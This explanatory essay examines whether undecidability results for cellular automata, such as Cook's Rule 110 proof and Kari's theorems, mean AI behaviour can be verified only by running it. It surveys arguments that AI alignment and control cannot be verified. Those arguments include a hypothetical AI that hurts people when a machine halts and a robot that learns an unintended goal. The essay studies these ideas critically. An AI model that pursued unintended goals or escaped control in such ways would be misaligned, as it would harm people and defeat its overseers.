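# What Undecidability in Cellular Automata Implies about Predicting Learned AI Behaviour

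## What is the argument from cellular automata to unpredictable AI?

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, which all update at once by the same local rule. Mathematicians have proved that for some of these rules, including some that fit on one line, no algorithm can work out what every starting pattern will eventually do. Several writers on artificial intelligence see a parallel with trained AI systems, which also run on rules that their makers can inspect. They argue that the makers could know every number in a system and still have no way to find out what it will do except to run it. That would matter for AI safety, since developers would like to know that a system is safe before they switch it on.

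### Rule 110

The standard small example is an automaton with the name Rule 110. Its grid is a single row of cells, endless in both directions, and each cell holds a 0 or a 1. What a cell holds next depends on what it and its two neighbours hold now. Three cells can hold eight combinations, so a table with eight entries is the whole rule:

| Left, centre and right cell now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
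|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell at the next step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule is named 110 because the bottom row, read as a binary number, equals 110 in decimal. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, Cook (2009) summarises the table by saying that a 0 becomes a 1 if its right-hand neighbour is a 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both neighbours are 1s.

Take a row of 0s with a single 1 in it. The cell just left of the 1 has the neighbourhood 001, so it becomes a 1. The original 1 has the neighbourhood 010 and stays as it is. The cell on its right has 100 and remains a 0, and everywhere else the neighbourhood is 000 and nothing changes. After one step, then, the row contains 11. At the second step the cell left of the pair again has 001 and becomes a 1, while the two existing 1s have 011 and 110 and both survive. The row now contains 111. Up to here the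 pattern has simply grown leftwards by one cell a step, and a reader might guess that it will go on like that. But at the third step the middle 1 has the neighbourhood 111, and a hole opens:

```
start    0 0 0 1 0
step 1   0 0 1 1 0
step 2   0 1 1 1 0
step 3   1 1 0 1 0
```

A pattern's fate is what it eventually does. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist Stephen Wolfram asks whether patterns die out, become repetitive or grow for ever. An illustration on the book's website, Wolfram Science, shows four starting patterns evolving under a single rule, which has four colours rather than the two states of Rule 110. One pattern dies out after 36 steps and another after 1,017. The outcome of the other two is still unclear after a million steps, and running them for longer may or may not settle it.

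### Questions that no algorithm can answer

An algorithm is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. Alan Turing made this idea exact in 1936 with what is now called a Turing machine, which has a finite table of rules and a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Some Turing machines can imitate any other, given a description of it on the tape. By extension, any system is called Turing-universal if it can carry out any computation, given a suitable starting state and unlimited memory and time.

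A decision problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, usually an infinite one, such as "is this number prime?" asked of every whole number. An algorithm decides the problem if it stops with the right answer in every case, and the problem is undecidable if no single algorithm does so. Undecidability is a property of the whole family, because for any one question, either the algorithm "print yes" or the algorithm "print no" gives the right answer.

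The classic undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. If some program H could always do this correctly, we could use it to build a second program, D, that takes the text of a program p as input. D first runs H to find out whether p stops when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever; if H outputs no, D stops. When D is given its own text, it therefore stops exactly when H outputs that it won't. H is wrong in either case, so no such program can exist.

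The halting problem is undecidable, but it is semi-decidable. This means that a search can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run for ever on a "no". Here the search consists of running the program and waiting for it to stop. The reverse question, whether a program runs for ever, is not semi-decidable. If it were, one could run a search for each answer side by side, and one of the two would always finish, which would decide the halting problem.

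Many questions are decidable but take a lot of time or memory to answer. Complexity theorists classify them by how these requirements grow with the length of the input. "Polynomial" below means at most some fixed power of that length.

- **NC**: problems that polynomially many processors, working in parallel, can solve in time bounded by a power of the logarithm of the input's length.
- **P**: problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time.
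- **NP**: problems where every "yes" has a proof that a machine can check in polynomial time.
- **coNP**: the same, but for every "no".
- **PSPACE**: problems that a machine can solve with polynomial memory, however long it takes.
- **EXPSPACE**: problems that a machine can solve with memory that grows exponentially.

Each class contains the ones above it, except that neither NP nor coNP is known to contain the other. A problem is "hard" for a class if every problem in the class translates efficiently into it, and "complete" if it is also in the class. We don't yet know whether P and NP differ. Every problem in these classes is decidable.

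### Weights, passes and training

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. In a simple one, each layer takes a list x from the layer before and computes σ(Wx + b). It multiplies the entries of x by the fixed numbers in W, adds up the products, adds the fixed numbers in b, and applies a simple function σ, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. The numbers in W and b are called weights, and a large model has billions of them. A forward pass is one run through all the layers, from input to output.

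A language model takes in text split into words or pieces of words (tokens), and a forward pass yields a probability for each possible next token. To produce more than one token, software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs another pass on the longer text. *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding* (Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans, 2026) says that this loop normally continues until the model produces a special halt token or the text fills the context window, the maximum length the model can take in. If the software always picks the most probable token, each state of the text determines the next one, as in an automaton.

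Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The training specification is everything that goes into this process: the architecture, the data and their order, the loss function, the optimiser (the procedure that turns errors into adjustments) and the random seed. If the hardware does its arithmetic the same way each time, the specification fixes the weights, much as Rule 110 and a starting row fix all the later rows.

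We can learn how the finished model behaves in two broad ways. Simulation means running the model, or an exact copy, on particular inputs and observing what it does. Static analysis means deriving facts about its behaviour from the weights or code, without running it on the inputs those facts cover. For example, if a toy network computes 3x + 2, trying x = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 and recording the results is simulation. Working out from the formula that the output cannot exceed 5 when x lies between 0 and 1 is static analysis, and it covers infinitely many inputs without running the network on any of them.

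### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument goes as follows.

1. For some cellular automata, no algorithm decides the fate of every starting pattern, although the rule is fully known.
2. This follows from universality. The automata in question can carry out any computation, so an algorithm that decided every pattern's fate would also decide the halting problem.
3. Learned AI systems are Turing-universal too.
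4. So no algorithm can predict their behaviour from their weights or from their training specification.
5. So the only way to verify how such a system behaves is to run it.

Rule 110 illustrates the first two steps. Cook shows how to turn any Turing machine and its tape into a starting row, with repeating patterns on both sides, from which Rule 110 eventually produces the sequence 01101001101000 if and only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always tell whether the sequence will appear would therefore solve the halting problem. Wolfram suspects that, for almost any system whose behaviour looks complex, almost any non-trivial question about its state after infinitely many steps is undecidable.

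For step 3, Lewandowski and colleagues proved that a publicly available language model, Llama 4, can simulate any algorithm if its loop can work through a text of unlimited length. They proved the same for untrained networks with random weights. Step 4 has a formal counterpart in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026). The paper defines a "universal alignment verifier" as an algorithm that decides, for any program, whether the function the program computes belongs to a given set of acceptable functions.

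### Who argues this way, and how far they go

Wolfram connects automata and AI most directly, though he puts little weight on undecidability itself. His argument in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?* (2023) builds on computational irreducibility. A process is irreducible if nobody can compute its outcome with substantially less work than running it step by step. Wolfram argues that an AI system that uses the full power of computation will be irreducible, and that no set of rules can then guarantee it will "never do anything bad". He also argues that nobody can tell from a set of training examples whether the resulting system will be capable of some particular thing, or prove a theorem that it will never do anything "crazy", on any realistic definition of crazy. These claims amount to step 4, applied to both the trained system and its training data.

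At step 5 he is more pessimistic than the argument requires, because he also doubts that running the system would tell us much. The AI may pass every test somebody happens to try, but that wouldn't show what it will do in an earthquake unlike any before it. As he puts it, "We basically won't know until it happens." He adds that nobody can prove such things about people in charge either.

Wolfram hedges in two places in the essay. He writes that every irreducible system contains "pockets of computational reducibility", features that someone can predict even though the whole system is unpredictable. He also has doubts about step 3, because in most neural networks the data just "ripples once through the system", and a computation that shallow cannot be irreducible. ChatGPT's loop, which feeds its own text back in, may be universal "in some formal sense", but he presumes that in practice it does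 almost only shallow computation. A year later, in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), he summed up irreducibility as the need to "explicitly run the rules". He was talking there about problems in natural science, which he thinks neural networks handle badly.

In August 2023 the podcaster Joe Walker asked Wolfram whether irreducibility must rule out a mathematical definition of alignment, the task of making AI systems act in line with human values and intentions. Wolfram said yes, but most of his answer had little to do with computation. He said that people and cultures aspire to different things, so there is no single ideal for mathematics to capture. He then used irreducibility to argue against the hope that a fixed system of laws could constrain an AI: "There will always be an unexpected consequence." He proposed a list of perhaps a couple of hundred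 principles from which people could choose, such as that an AI must always have an owner. Someone posted the exchange on a forum under the title *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, and one reader replied that it was sensible enough on the social side but left out the technical problem of how to guarantee that an AI sticks to the principles people choose.

In the forum essay *Pessimism about AI Safety*, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that aligning an AI requires predicting its behaviour. One objection is that we can know a Go program will play to win without foreseeing its next move, so knowing a system's goals, or its utility function, should be enough. They reply that this depends on what a utility function is. If it is a summary of what the system tends to do, then knowing it already requires predicting behaviour. If the system acquired it in training, it may differ from what the trainers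 intended. For example, a robot that learned to find the red square in a maze may start painting the floor once it has access to red paint. A utility function wired in by hand would solve the problem, but the essay calls this a technological fantasy.

The two authors use a 2021 proof by Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues to address whether such systems can be predicted. Imagine an AI that passes its input to a Turing machine and begins to hurt people if that machine halts. An algorithm that could sort every AI into safe and unsafe would have to sort this one too, which would mean solving the halting problem, and no algorithm can do that. The two authors acknowledge that the proof has limits. By the same reasoning, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it behaves like a calculator, yet engineers still build reliable calculators. They conclude that the burden of proof falls on the developer,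 who would have to show that a highly intelligent system is not universal in the relevant way.

Their other argument does not rely on the halting problem. They assume that no intelligent system can be certain of the result of its own deliberation before it has gone through the reasons. But an algorithm that predicted the system's safety would have to be simpler than the system, so a sufficiently intelligent system could run the algorithm on itself and know the result in advance. They conclude that no such algorithm exists. They admit that the assumption rests on intuition, and that the argument does not rule out probabilistic prediction, since people often forecast their own choices with fair confidence.

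Kuhn's shorter follow-up, *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, leaves that second argument aside and uses "prediction" strictly, to mean knowing the result of a computation without running it. With this definition he has to face step 5, which he does not find reassuring. He writes that running a system to see what it has learned is feasible with a chess program, but not with a potentially dangerous general intelligence. He asks readers to consider that such a system may be inherently unsafe and that nobody should ever build it. He compares this to fire, which people tamed by working out where to use it, not by making the flames themselves safe. One commenter replied that he had long ago given up on guarantees of safety and that most of the community seemed to have done the same.

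Academic versions of the argument make stronger claims. In *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) argue that any artificial general intelligence must be universal, and that nobody can fully predict or control a universal system from outside. Systems confined to a weak logic such as Presburger arithmetic, which has addition but no multiplication, are predictable but, in their view, too limited to be generally intelligent. The journal version, *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026), adds a proof from the halting problem that the controllability of AI agents is undecidable. Hector Zenil, its senior author, said in King's College London's *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (2026) that "sufficiently strong AI cannot be fully controlled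 or predicted". The group proposes a population of competing AI systems with different goals, which would keep one another in check, rather than more testing.

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes a narrower claim, that there is a limit on any general procedure for certifying alignment in open-ended use. It relies on a 2026 result by Agarwal that checking a non-trivial alignment property over all of a system's possible inputs is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, which make a single pass, and undecidable for Turing-universal architectures. The paper grants that particular systems and properties may still be easy to check.

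## What has been proved undecidable about cellular automata?

Undecidability theorems about cellular automata come in two kinds. Some are about a single rule, such as Rule 110, and show that no algorithm can answer certain questions about its behaviour for every starting pattern. Others show that no algorithm can tell, for every possible rule, whether it has a given property, such as all activity eventually stopping. If we compare a rule to a trained network and a starting pattern to its input, the first kind is about one network on all its inputs, and the second is about every possible network. Mathematicians prove the first kind by building a computer inside the automaton, and derive most theorems of the second kind from a puzzle with coloured tiles.

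### Computers in the Game of Life

John Conway invented the Game of Life in 1970. It runs on an endless square grid whose cells are alive or dead. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are (Kari, 2026, *Cellular Automata*). A two-by-two block of living cells never changes, and a line of three flips between horizontal and vertical. A glider is a small pattern that reappears a little further along a diagonal every few steps. A glider gun repeatedly returns to its starting shape and sends out gliders as it does so.

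These parts are enough to build a computer. A stream of gliders can carry a signal, with a glider for 1 and a gap for 0. Two gliders that collide in the right way destroy each other. If a gun fires steadily across the stream, its gliders get through only where the stream has a gap, which makes a NOT gate. Other arrangements provide the remaining logic gates and a memory. In 2000 Paul Rendell built a complete Turing machine from such parts.

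A Life pattern can imitate any Turing machine and its tape, and it can be built so that some visible event happens exactly when the machine halts. Predicting whether the event will happen then amounts to solving the halting problem. Kari states the resulting theorem for extinction, which is that no program can correctly determine for every finite pattern whether it will die out. Elwyn Berlekamp, Conway and Richard Guy sketched the proof in their 1982 book *Winning Ways for your Mathematical Plays*. The missing details are not easy to fill in, because the machine has to destroy all its own guns and stray gliders when it halts. A fully detailed construction exists for a less demanding event, the appearance of one particular small pattern somewhere on the grid.

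A cellular automaton never stops updating, so we have to choose an event to represent halting. Richard (2008) explains in *Rule 110* that cellular automata have no standard definition of universality, both because they never stop and because their grids are infinite. He calls an automaton universal if, for any Turing machine, a simple procedure turns the machine's input into a starting row from which a certain word of 0s and 1s eventually appears if and only if the machine halts on that input.

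### Cook's proof for Rule 110

Rule 110 leaves much less room for building machines than Life does, because it has only one dimension and neighbourhoods of three cells. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that it was universal, and Cook proved it in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. Cook had worked out the basic construction by 1994, while he was Wolfram's assistant, and published it in 2004. Rule 110 has many moving patterns, but Richard writes that nobody could make it imitate a Turing machine directly. The proof therefore uses two simpler kinds of machine as intermediate steps.

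One of these is the tag system, which has a string of letters and a word for each letter of its alphabet. At every step it deletes a fixed number of letters from the front of the string and adds a word at the back, which depends only on the first letter deleted. This looks feeble, but tag systems can do arithmetic. Cook mentions one by Liesbeth De Mol in which A adds CY, C adds A and Y adds AAA. It deletes two letters at a time, so the string AAA develops like this:

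```
AAA → ACY → YCY → YAAA → AAAAA
```

De Mol's system turns three letters into five, just as the "3x + 1" procedure turns 3 into 5. The procedure halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one, so 3 becomes 10 and then 5. Mathematicians have long asked whether every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 this way. Since Rule 110 can run De Mol's system, they could restate this as a question about what eventually happens to certain rows of cells.

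A tag system can simulate a Turing machine by treating the tape on each side of the head as a binary number and storing each number as the length of a run of letters. When the head moves one cell, one number doubles and the other halves. John Cocke and Marvin Minsky found a method of this kind in 1964.

The other intermediate machine is a cyclic tag system. It has only two letters, Y and N, and a list of words that it goes through in a circle. At each step it deletes the first letter of its tape. If that letter was a Y, it adds the current word at the end; if it was an N, it adds nothing. In both cases it moves on to the next word in the list. It halts if the tape is ever empty. Here are the first ten steps for the list (YYY, N) and the starting tape Y, which *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) uses to illustrate Cook's construction:

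| Step | Tape before | Current word | Letter deleted | Tape after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Y | YYY | Y | YYY |
| 2 | YYY | N | Y | YYN |
| 3 | YYN | YYY | Y | YNYYY |
| 4 | YNYYY | N | Y | NYYYN |
| 5 | NYYYN | YYY | N | YYYN |
| 6 | YYYN | N | Y | YYNN |
| 7 | YYNN | YYY | Y | YNNYYY |
| 8 | YNNYYY | N | Y | NNYYYN |
| 9 | NNYYYN | YYY | N | NYYYN |
| 10 | NYYYN | N | N | YYYN |

The tape is YYYN after steps 5 and 10, but the system has not entered a loop, because the next word is N after step 5 and YYY after step 10. Cook describes a graph of the system's first million steps as random-looking. With the list (YNN, N) instead, the tape goes from Y to YNN, NNN, NN, N and then nothing, so the system halts at step 5.

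A tag system is easy to turn into a cyclic one. If the tag system has six letters, the first becomes YNNNNN, the second NYNNNN, and so on. The cyclic system's list begins with the six words that these letters add, in the same order. The list advances by one word for each symbol deleted, so the system reaches the Y in a letter's code exactly when that letter's word is current. The remaining words in the list are empty. They are current while the system deletes the other letters of the same step, so those letters add nothing.

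The remaining step is to run the cyclic tag system in Rule 110. Rows in Rule 110 tend to settle into a regular background with small structures travelling across it, which Cook also calls gliders. When gliders meet, their exact spacing determines whether they pass through each other or turn into something else. Richard completes the proof using 18 kinds of glider and 23 kinds of collision.

The starting row encodes the cyclic tag system in three parts. The tape is in the middle. Each letter on it is a group of four stationary gliders, and the spacing within the group distinguishes Y from N. The list of words is to the right, repeated without end and moving left towards the tape. An endless, regular supply of gliders, which Cook calls ossifiers, comes from the left.

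1. The first letter of the tape collides with a marker in front of the current word, and the collision destroys the letter.
2. If the letter was an N, the collision produces a "rejector", which travels through the word and wipes it out.
3. If the letter was a Y, it produces an "acceptor", which converts the word into gliders that can pass through the tape.
4. These gliders come out on the far side of the tape and run into ossifiers, which turn them into new stationary letters at the tape's end.

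When the Turing machine halts, no more new letters are produced, and an ossifier eventually hits a letter that is already on the tape. This collision, which happens only after a halt, creates a glider that Cook labels F. The sequence that signals the halt, 01101001101000, first appears with this glider.

The construction only works if all the spacings are right. For example, every word's length has to be a multiple of six, so to run (YYY, N) in Rule 110 we would have to insert five Ns after every letter and five empty words after every word. The starting rows also contain gliders all the way out in both directions. Richard points out that the construction destroys gliders without making enough new ones, so it needs a constant supply from outside. Cook's theorem is therefore about rows that repeat a pattern for ever on each side. Unlike the theorem about Life, it does not cover finite patterns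 surrounded by 0s.

Questions that are undecidable for Rule 110 are also undecidable for any automaton that can simulate it. Noronha (2026), in *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer*, built such an automaton by assigning rules 36, 37 and 5 to successive cells of a row in a repeating sequence. Each rule alone produces only frozen or oscillating patterns, so studying the rules separately would not reveal that together they can simulate Rule 110. If 100 stands for a 0 and 000 for a 1, three steps of the mixture reproduce one step of Rule 110 exactly.

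### No algorithm recognises the rules under which everything dies

A configuration of a cellular automaton assigns a state to every cell of its infinite grid. The automaton is nilpotent if every starting configuration ends in the same uniform configuration, such as all 0s. Although this behaviour is simple, Kari proved in 1992 that no algorithm can decide whether any given automaton is nilpotent, even in one dimension. *Cold Dynamics in Cellular Automata* (Theyssier, 2022) describes this as probably the flagship result on automata that settle down, and notes that a much earlier paper already contained it implicitly.

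The proof relies on Wang tiles, which are squares with coloured edges. The tiling problem is to determine whether copies of a given finite set of tiles can cover the plane, without being turned, so that touching edges have the same colour. Robert Berger proved in 1966 that this problem is undecidable. Tiling is connected to computation because suitable colours can force each row of tiles to represent the next step of a Turing machine.

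Running two searches side by side does not solve the tiling problem. One search would look for a square that the set of tiles cannot cover, which must exist if the set cannot cover the plane. The other would look for a block of tiles that covers the plane by repetition. But some sets can cover the plane only in patterns that never repeat, and for these both searches would run for ever. *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions* (2025) shows an early example by Ammann, with just 16 tiles.

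*Undecidable problems concerning CA* (2026) explains how to reduce the tiling problem to nilpotency in two dimensions. For any set of tiles, we construct an automaton whose states are the tiles and one extra state, q. A cell keeps its tile if the cell and its four neighbours all hold tiles and the colours match. Otherwise, its next state is q.

- If the tiles can cover the plane, then a correct covering is a configuration that never changes, and the automaton is not nilpotent.
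- If they cannot, then for some n they cannot even cover an n-by-n square. Every n-by-n square of the starting configuration must contain a mismatch or a q, so after one step there is a q in each of them. The q's spread to their neighbours until nothing else is left, and the automaton is nilpotent.

An algorithm that recognised nilpotent automata would therefore also solve the tiling problem. For example, suppose the only tile has a red left edge and a blue right edge. Two copies side by side never match, so every cell changes to q at the first step. If the right edge is also red, and the top and bottom edges are the same colour, a grid full of copies never changes.

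In a one-dimensional automaton, time can serve as the second dimension of a tiling. Kari used tile sets in which the colours of a tile's top and left edges determine the whole tile, and proved that the tiling problem is undecidable even for these sets. Each configuration is a diagonal line of tiles, and each step adds the next diagonal below it. Where no tile fits, the automaton inserts an extra tile, which then spreads. Gillibert (2013), in *The finiteness problem for automaton semigroups is undecidable*, adapted this construction to another kind of machine and called the extra tile the "mistake" tile.

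Nilpotency, the property of erasing every configuration within some fixed number of steps, is semi-decidable. For any given number of steps, a program can go through the finitely many blocks of cells that could affect a single cell in that time and check whether the cell always ends in the same state. If the automaton is nilpotent, trying larger and larger numbers of steps will eventually confirm it, but no algorithm can determine when to stop searching if it isn't. For each k, there are finitely many nilpotent one-dimensional rules with k states in which a cell depends only on itself and its right-hand neighbour, so there is a longest time that any of them takes to erase a configuration. If an algorithm could compute even an upper bound on this time for each k, we could decide whether such a rule is nilpotent by running the search up to the bound. Since that problem is undecidable, no such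 algorithm exists, and some nilpotent rules take an extremely long time to erase a configuration.

### Reversibility and limit sets

Whether a pattern survives depends on the distant future, but in two dimensions even questions about a single step can be undecidable. An automaton is reversible if no two configurations have the same successor, so the present always determines the past. Kari proved that no algorithm can determine, for every two-dimensional rule, whether it is reversible.

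His proof also starts from a given set of tiles. Each cell of the automaton holds a tile from this set, a second tile from a set called Snakes, and a bit. The Snakes tile has an arrow that points to a neighbouring cell. If the colours around the cell match for both tiles, the cell adds that neighbour's bit to its own, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. Otherwise, it does nothing.

If the given tiles can cover the plane, we can take a correct covering in both layers and set all the bits either to 0 or to 1. Both configurations turn into the one with only 0s, so the automaton is not reversible. Conversely, suppose that two different configurations have the same successor. They must differ in the bit of some cell. For the difference to disappear, the bits in the next cell along the arrow must also differ, and so on, which gives an endless path without any mismatches. Kari designed Snakes so that any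 such path fills squares of every size. The given tiles can therefore cover squares of every size, and so the whole plane. The automaton is thus reversible exactly when the tiles cannot cover the plane. A similar proof with a special set of 23 tiles shows that it is also undecidable whether a two-dimensional rule is surjective, meaning that every configuration has a predecessor.

Kari's most general theorem concerns limit sets. The limit set of an automaton contains every configuration that can still appear after any number of steps. *Rice's theorem for generic limit sets of cellular automata* (Delacourt, 2021) gives the example of a rule that makes a cell 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbours are 1 now. Any gap between two 1s widens by two cells each step, so no short gap can remain after many steps. The limit set therefore contains only rows whose 1s form a single unbroken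 run.

*Undecidable Properties of Limit Set Dynamics of Cellular Automata* (Di Lena and Margara, 2009) defines a property of limit sets as one that automata with the same limit set always share. Such a property is trivial if all automata have it or none do. Kari proved in 1994 that every non-trivial property of limit sets is undecidable, a counterpart to Rice's theorem about computer programs. For instance, no algorithm can always tell from an automaton's rule whether a given finite sequence of cell states occurs in the limit set.

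The theorem is about which configurations are in the limit set, and it does not cover everything an automaton does with them. For example, Di Lena and Margara mention that for one-dimensional automata it is decidable whether any configuration returns to itself after a given number of steps. They also show that many other questions of this sort are undecidable, including whether the automaton leaves every configuration in its limit set unchanged.

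Kari's proof places no limit on the number of states, so it left open whether more properties become decidable when that number is small and fixed. *Revisiting the Rice Theorem of Cellular Automata* (Guillon and Richard, 2010) showed that this restriction makes little difference. For one-dimensional automata with two states, surjectivity is a decidable property of the limit set, and every other property of the limit set is trivial or undecidable. If a rule is not surjective, some blocks of 0s and 1s can never appear after the first step, so the proof can use them as markers that let a two-state automaton simulate one with many more states.

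The generic limit set leaves out behaviour that only atypical starting configurations produce. In the example with the widening gaps, it contains only the row of 0s. Delacourt proved that all non-trivial properties of generic limit sets are undecidable too, so restricting attention to typical starting configurations doesn't remove the undecidability. For each Turing machine, he constructed an automaton that has one generic limit set if the machine halts and a different one if it doesn't. The rules in these proofs are contrived, however, and the theorems don't show how often a rule chosen for another purpose would be hard to analyse.

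### What algorithms can decide

We can find out what a finite pattern will look like after a fixed number of steps by running it, although this may take a long time. Many questions about all starting rows at once are also decidable. For example, a program can determine whether Rule 110 can produce a particular block of cells at step 50, because the block depends on only a finite stretch of the starting row and the program can try every possibility for that stretch. Wolfram notes that in one dimension, questions about a finite number of steps tend to be decidable, but almost all questions about what happens in the limit are not.

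Amoroso and Patt showed in 1972 that surjectivity and reversibility are decidable in one dimension. We can see how by looking for a predecessor of the block 01010 in Rule 110. We build the predecessor from left to right and need to remember only its last two cells at each step. The rule gives a 0 only for the neighbourhoods 111, 100 and 000.

1. For the first 0, the last two cells must be 11 or 00.
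2. The 1 that follows requires 110 or 001, so the last two cells are now 10 or 01.
3. The next 0 requires 100, which leaves 00.
4. The next 1 requires 001, which leaves 01.
5. The final 0 is impossible, because 010 and 011 both give a 1.

The block 01010 has no predecessor under Rule 110, so the rule is not surjective. A systematic search can find such blocks by extending them one cell at a time and recording which pairs of cells a predecessor could end in. There are only four pairs, and therefore sixteen sets of pairs, so the search always ends. This method fails in two dimensions because the border of a region gets longer as the region grows, so there is no limit to how much the search would have to record.

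### Rule 1004600

The four-colour automaton in Wolfram's illustration has the code number 1004600. Its colours are numbered from 0 to 3, and the next colour of a cell depends only on the total of its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Written in base 4, the code number gives the table:

| Total of the three cells | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
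| Next colour | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

A lone 3 in a row of 0s disappears in one step. A lone 1 becomes 222, then 30103, then a lone 2, then 333. Wolfram tried four starting patterns, and two died out early. The other two were 31,000 and 39,718 cells wide after a million steps, and 339,028 and 390,023 cells wide after ten million, but he still could not tell what would happen to them.

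That does not prove that the fate of patterns under this rule is undecidable. Undecidability is a property of the whole family of patterns, and these are only two of them. A pattern can also last a long time and still be easy to predict. For example, a pattern that counted down from a 40-digit binary number and vanished at zero could survive for a trillion steps, yet anyone who understood it could tell at the start when it would vanish. Rule 1004600 might have a shortcut that nobody has noticed.

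To prove undecidability, we would need a construction like Cook's that turns every Turing machine into a starting pattern for this rule. Wolfram does not give one. He suspects that the rule is computationally irreducible and infers that its long-run behaviour is undecidable. His illustration shows how quickly an observer can get stuck trying to predict what even a small rule will do from simple starting patterns.

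### Conditions of the theorems

*Self-referential basis of undecidable dynamics* (Prokopenko, Harré and colleagues, 2017) compares undecidability in automata, Turing machines and formal logic. It traces undecidability to three features: programs can serve as data for other programs, the system can implement negation, and its medium is infinite. It also distinguishes undecidability from chaos. A chaotic system is hard to predict because small errors in our knowledge of its starting state grow quickly. The theorems above assume that we know the rule and the starting state perfectly, so better measurement would not help. The theorems depend on three other conditions.

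These undecidability results require unlimited space. Cook's starting rows extend for ever in both directions, a Turing machine in Life may need an ever longer tape, and the tiling problem is about an infinite plane. A finite grid has only finitely many configurations, so the automaton must eventually repeat one, and a program with enough memory can find out what happens by simulating the automaton until it does.

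Questions about a pattern's fate are undecidable only if time is unlimited too. Whether a pattern in Life will ever die out is undecidable, but whether it will die out within a billion steps is decidable. The undecidability theorems on reversibility and surjectivity in two dimensions don't require unlimited time, because they concern a single step on an infinite grid.

The theorems rule out a single algorithm that is right in every case. They still allow proofs about individual patterns, and algorithms that answer correctly for many patterns and give no answer for the rest. For example, checking one cycle proves that a block in Life will never change and that a glider gun on an otherwise empty grid will keep firing forever. The same reasoning covers infinite families, such as all patterns made of blocks placed well apart. Somebody who can choose which patterns to build may therefore be able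 to use only those whose behaviour is easy to prove.

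## Does the lack of a shortcut mean a system must be run to be predicted?

Undecidability does not support the conclusion of the argument from cellular automata, that the only way to verify how an AI system behaves is to run it. If no algorithm can decide whether each pattern in Life dies out, then running the patterns can't decide it either. A run can confirm that a pattern dies out, but if the pattern survives, the run may continue forever without giving an answer. A search through all possible proofs does at least as well, because the record of a run that ends in an empty grid is a proof that the pattern dies out, and the search will also find proofs that some patterns survive.

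The claim that a system must be run to be predicted requires computational irreducibility, which means that no other method of predicting the system takes much less computation than running it. We can still find out what an irreducible process will do by running it. For example, to find out whether a certain cell will hold a 1 at step one million, we can run the automaton for a million steps and look.

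Undecidability and irreducibility can occur separately. Every question about a fixed number of steps is decidable, even if the automaton is irreducible. Conversely, an automaton might take n² steps to simulate the first n steps of a universal machine. The fate of its patterns is then undecidable, but anyone who knows the construction can skip most of the steps by running the universal machine directly.

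Both kinds of question also arise for a single rule, Life Without Death, in which a cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on and never turns off again. Some patterns grow long "ladders" that can turn or block each other, and Griffeath and Moore used these to build logic circuits in *Life Without Death is P-complete*. They proved that the rule's long-term behaviour is undecidable for starting patterns with a repeating background, and that predicting its behaviour for a limited time is P-complete, which is the usual formal evidence that a process has no large shortcut.

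### What P-completeness shows about Rule 110

Neary and Woods (2006) proved the same for Rule 110 in *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110*. The problem is to find the value of a cell after t steps, given the starting row. That value depends on 2t + 1 cells of the starting row. To compute it directly, we update 2t − 1 cells at the first step, 2t − 3 at the next, and so on down to one. This adds up to t² updates, or a million for a thousand steps. Since t² is polynomial in t, the problem is in P.

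To show that predicting Rule 110 is also hard for P, Neary and Woods needed an efficient way to translate any polynomial-time computation into Rule 110. Cook's original construction was too slow because its tag systems stored numbers as runs of letters, so a tape of 50 cells could need a run of 2⁵⁰ letters. Cook writes that the simulation was originally assumed to need exponential time, and he calls it surprising that polynomial time is enough.

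P-completeness is about parallel computing. With one processor for each cell, we can update a whole row at once, so t steps take t rounds. A method in the class NC would need far fewer rounds. For a million steps, it might need only a few hundred, since the logarithm in base 2 is about 20 and its square is 400. If Rule 110 had such a method, the translation would give one for every other problem in P, and P and NC would be the same class. Most complexity theorists expect the two classes to differ, but nobody has proved it. Anthropic's November 2026 proof that two algebraic classes differ does not settle this because, as Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains, it is about the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute certain polynomials.

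Even if P and NC differ, the theorem would not rule out substantial shortcuts, such as a method that predicts a million steps in a thousand rounds, or one that lets a single processor do much less than t² work. It also concerns the hardest starting rows, and others may be easy to predict. *Communication Complexity and Intrinsic Universality in Cellular Automata* (2009) uses automata that, like the one described above, imitate a Turing machine slowly, and predicting them is also P-complete.

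A universal cellular automaton can reproduce any given computation from some starting row, as Wolfram points out in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*. Its universality does not imply anything about one particular row, or about how long a particular result takes to compute. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, is therefore wrong to infer from the universality of Rule 110 that computing a cell in row N requires simulating every step in sequence, "without shortcuts".

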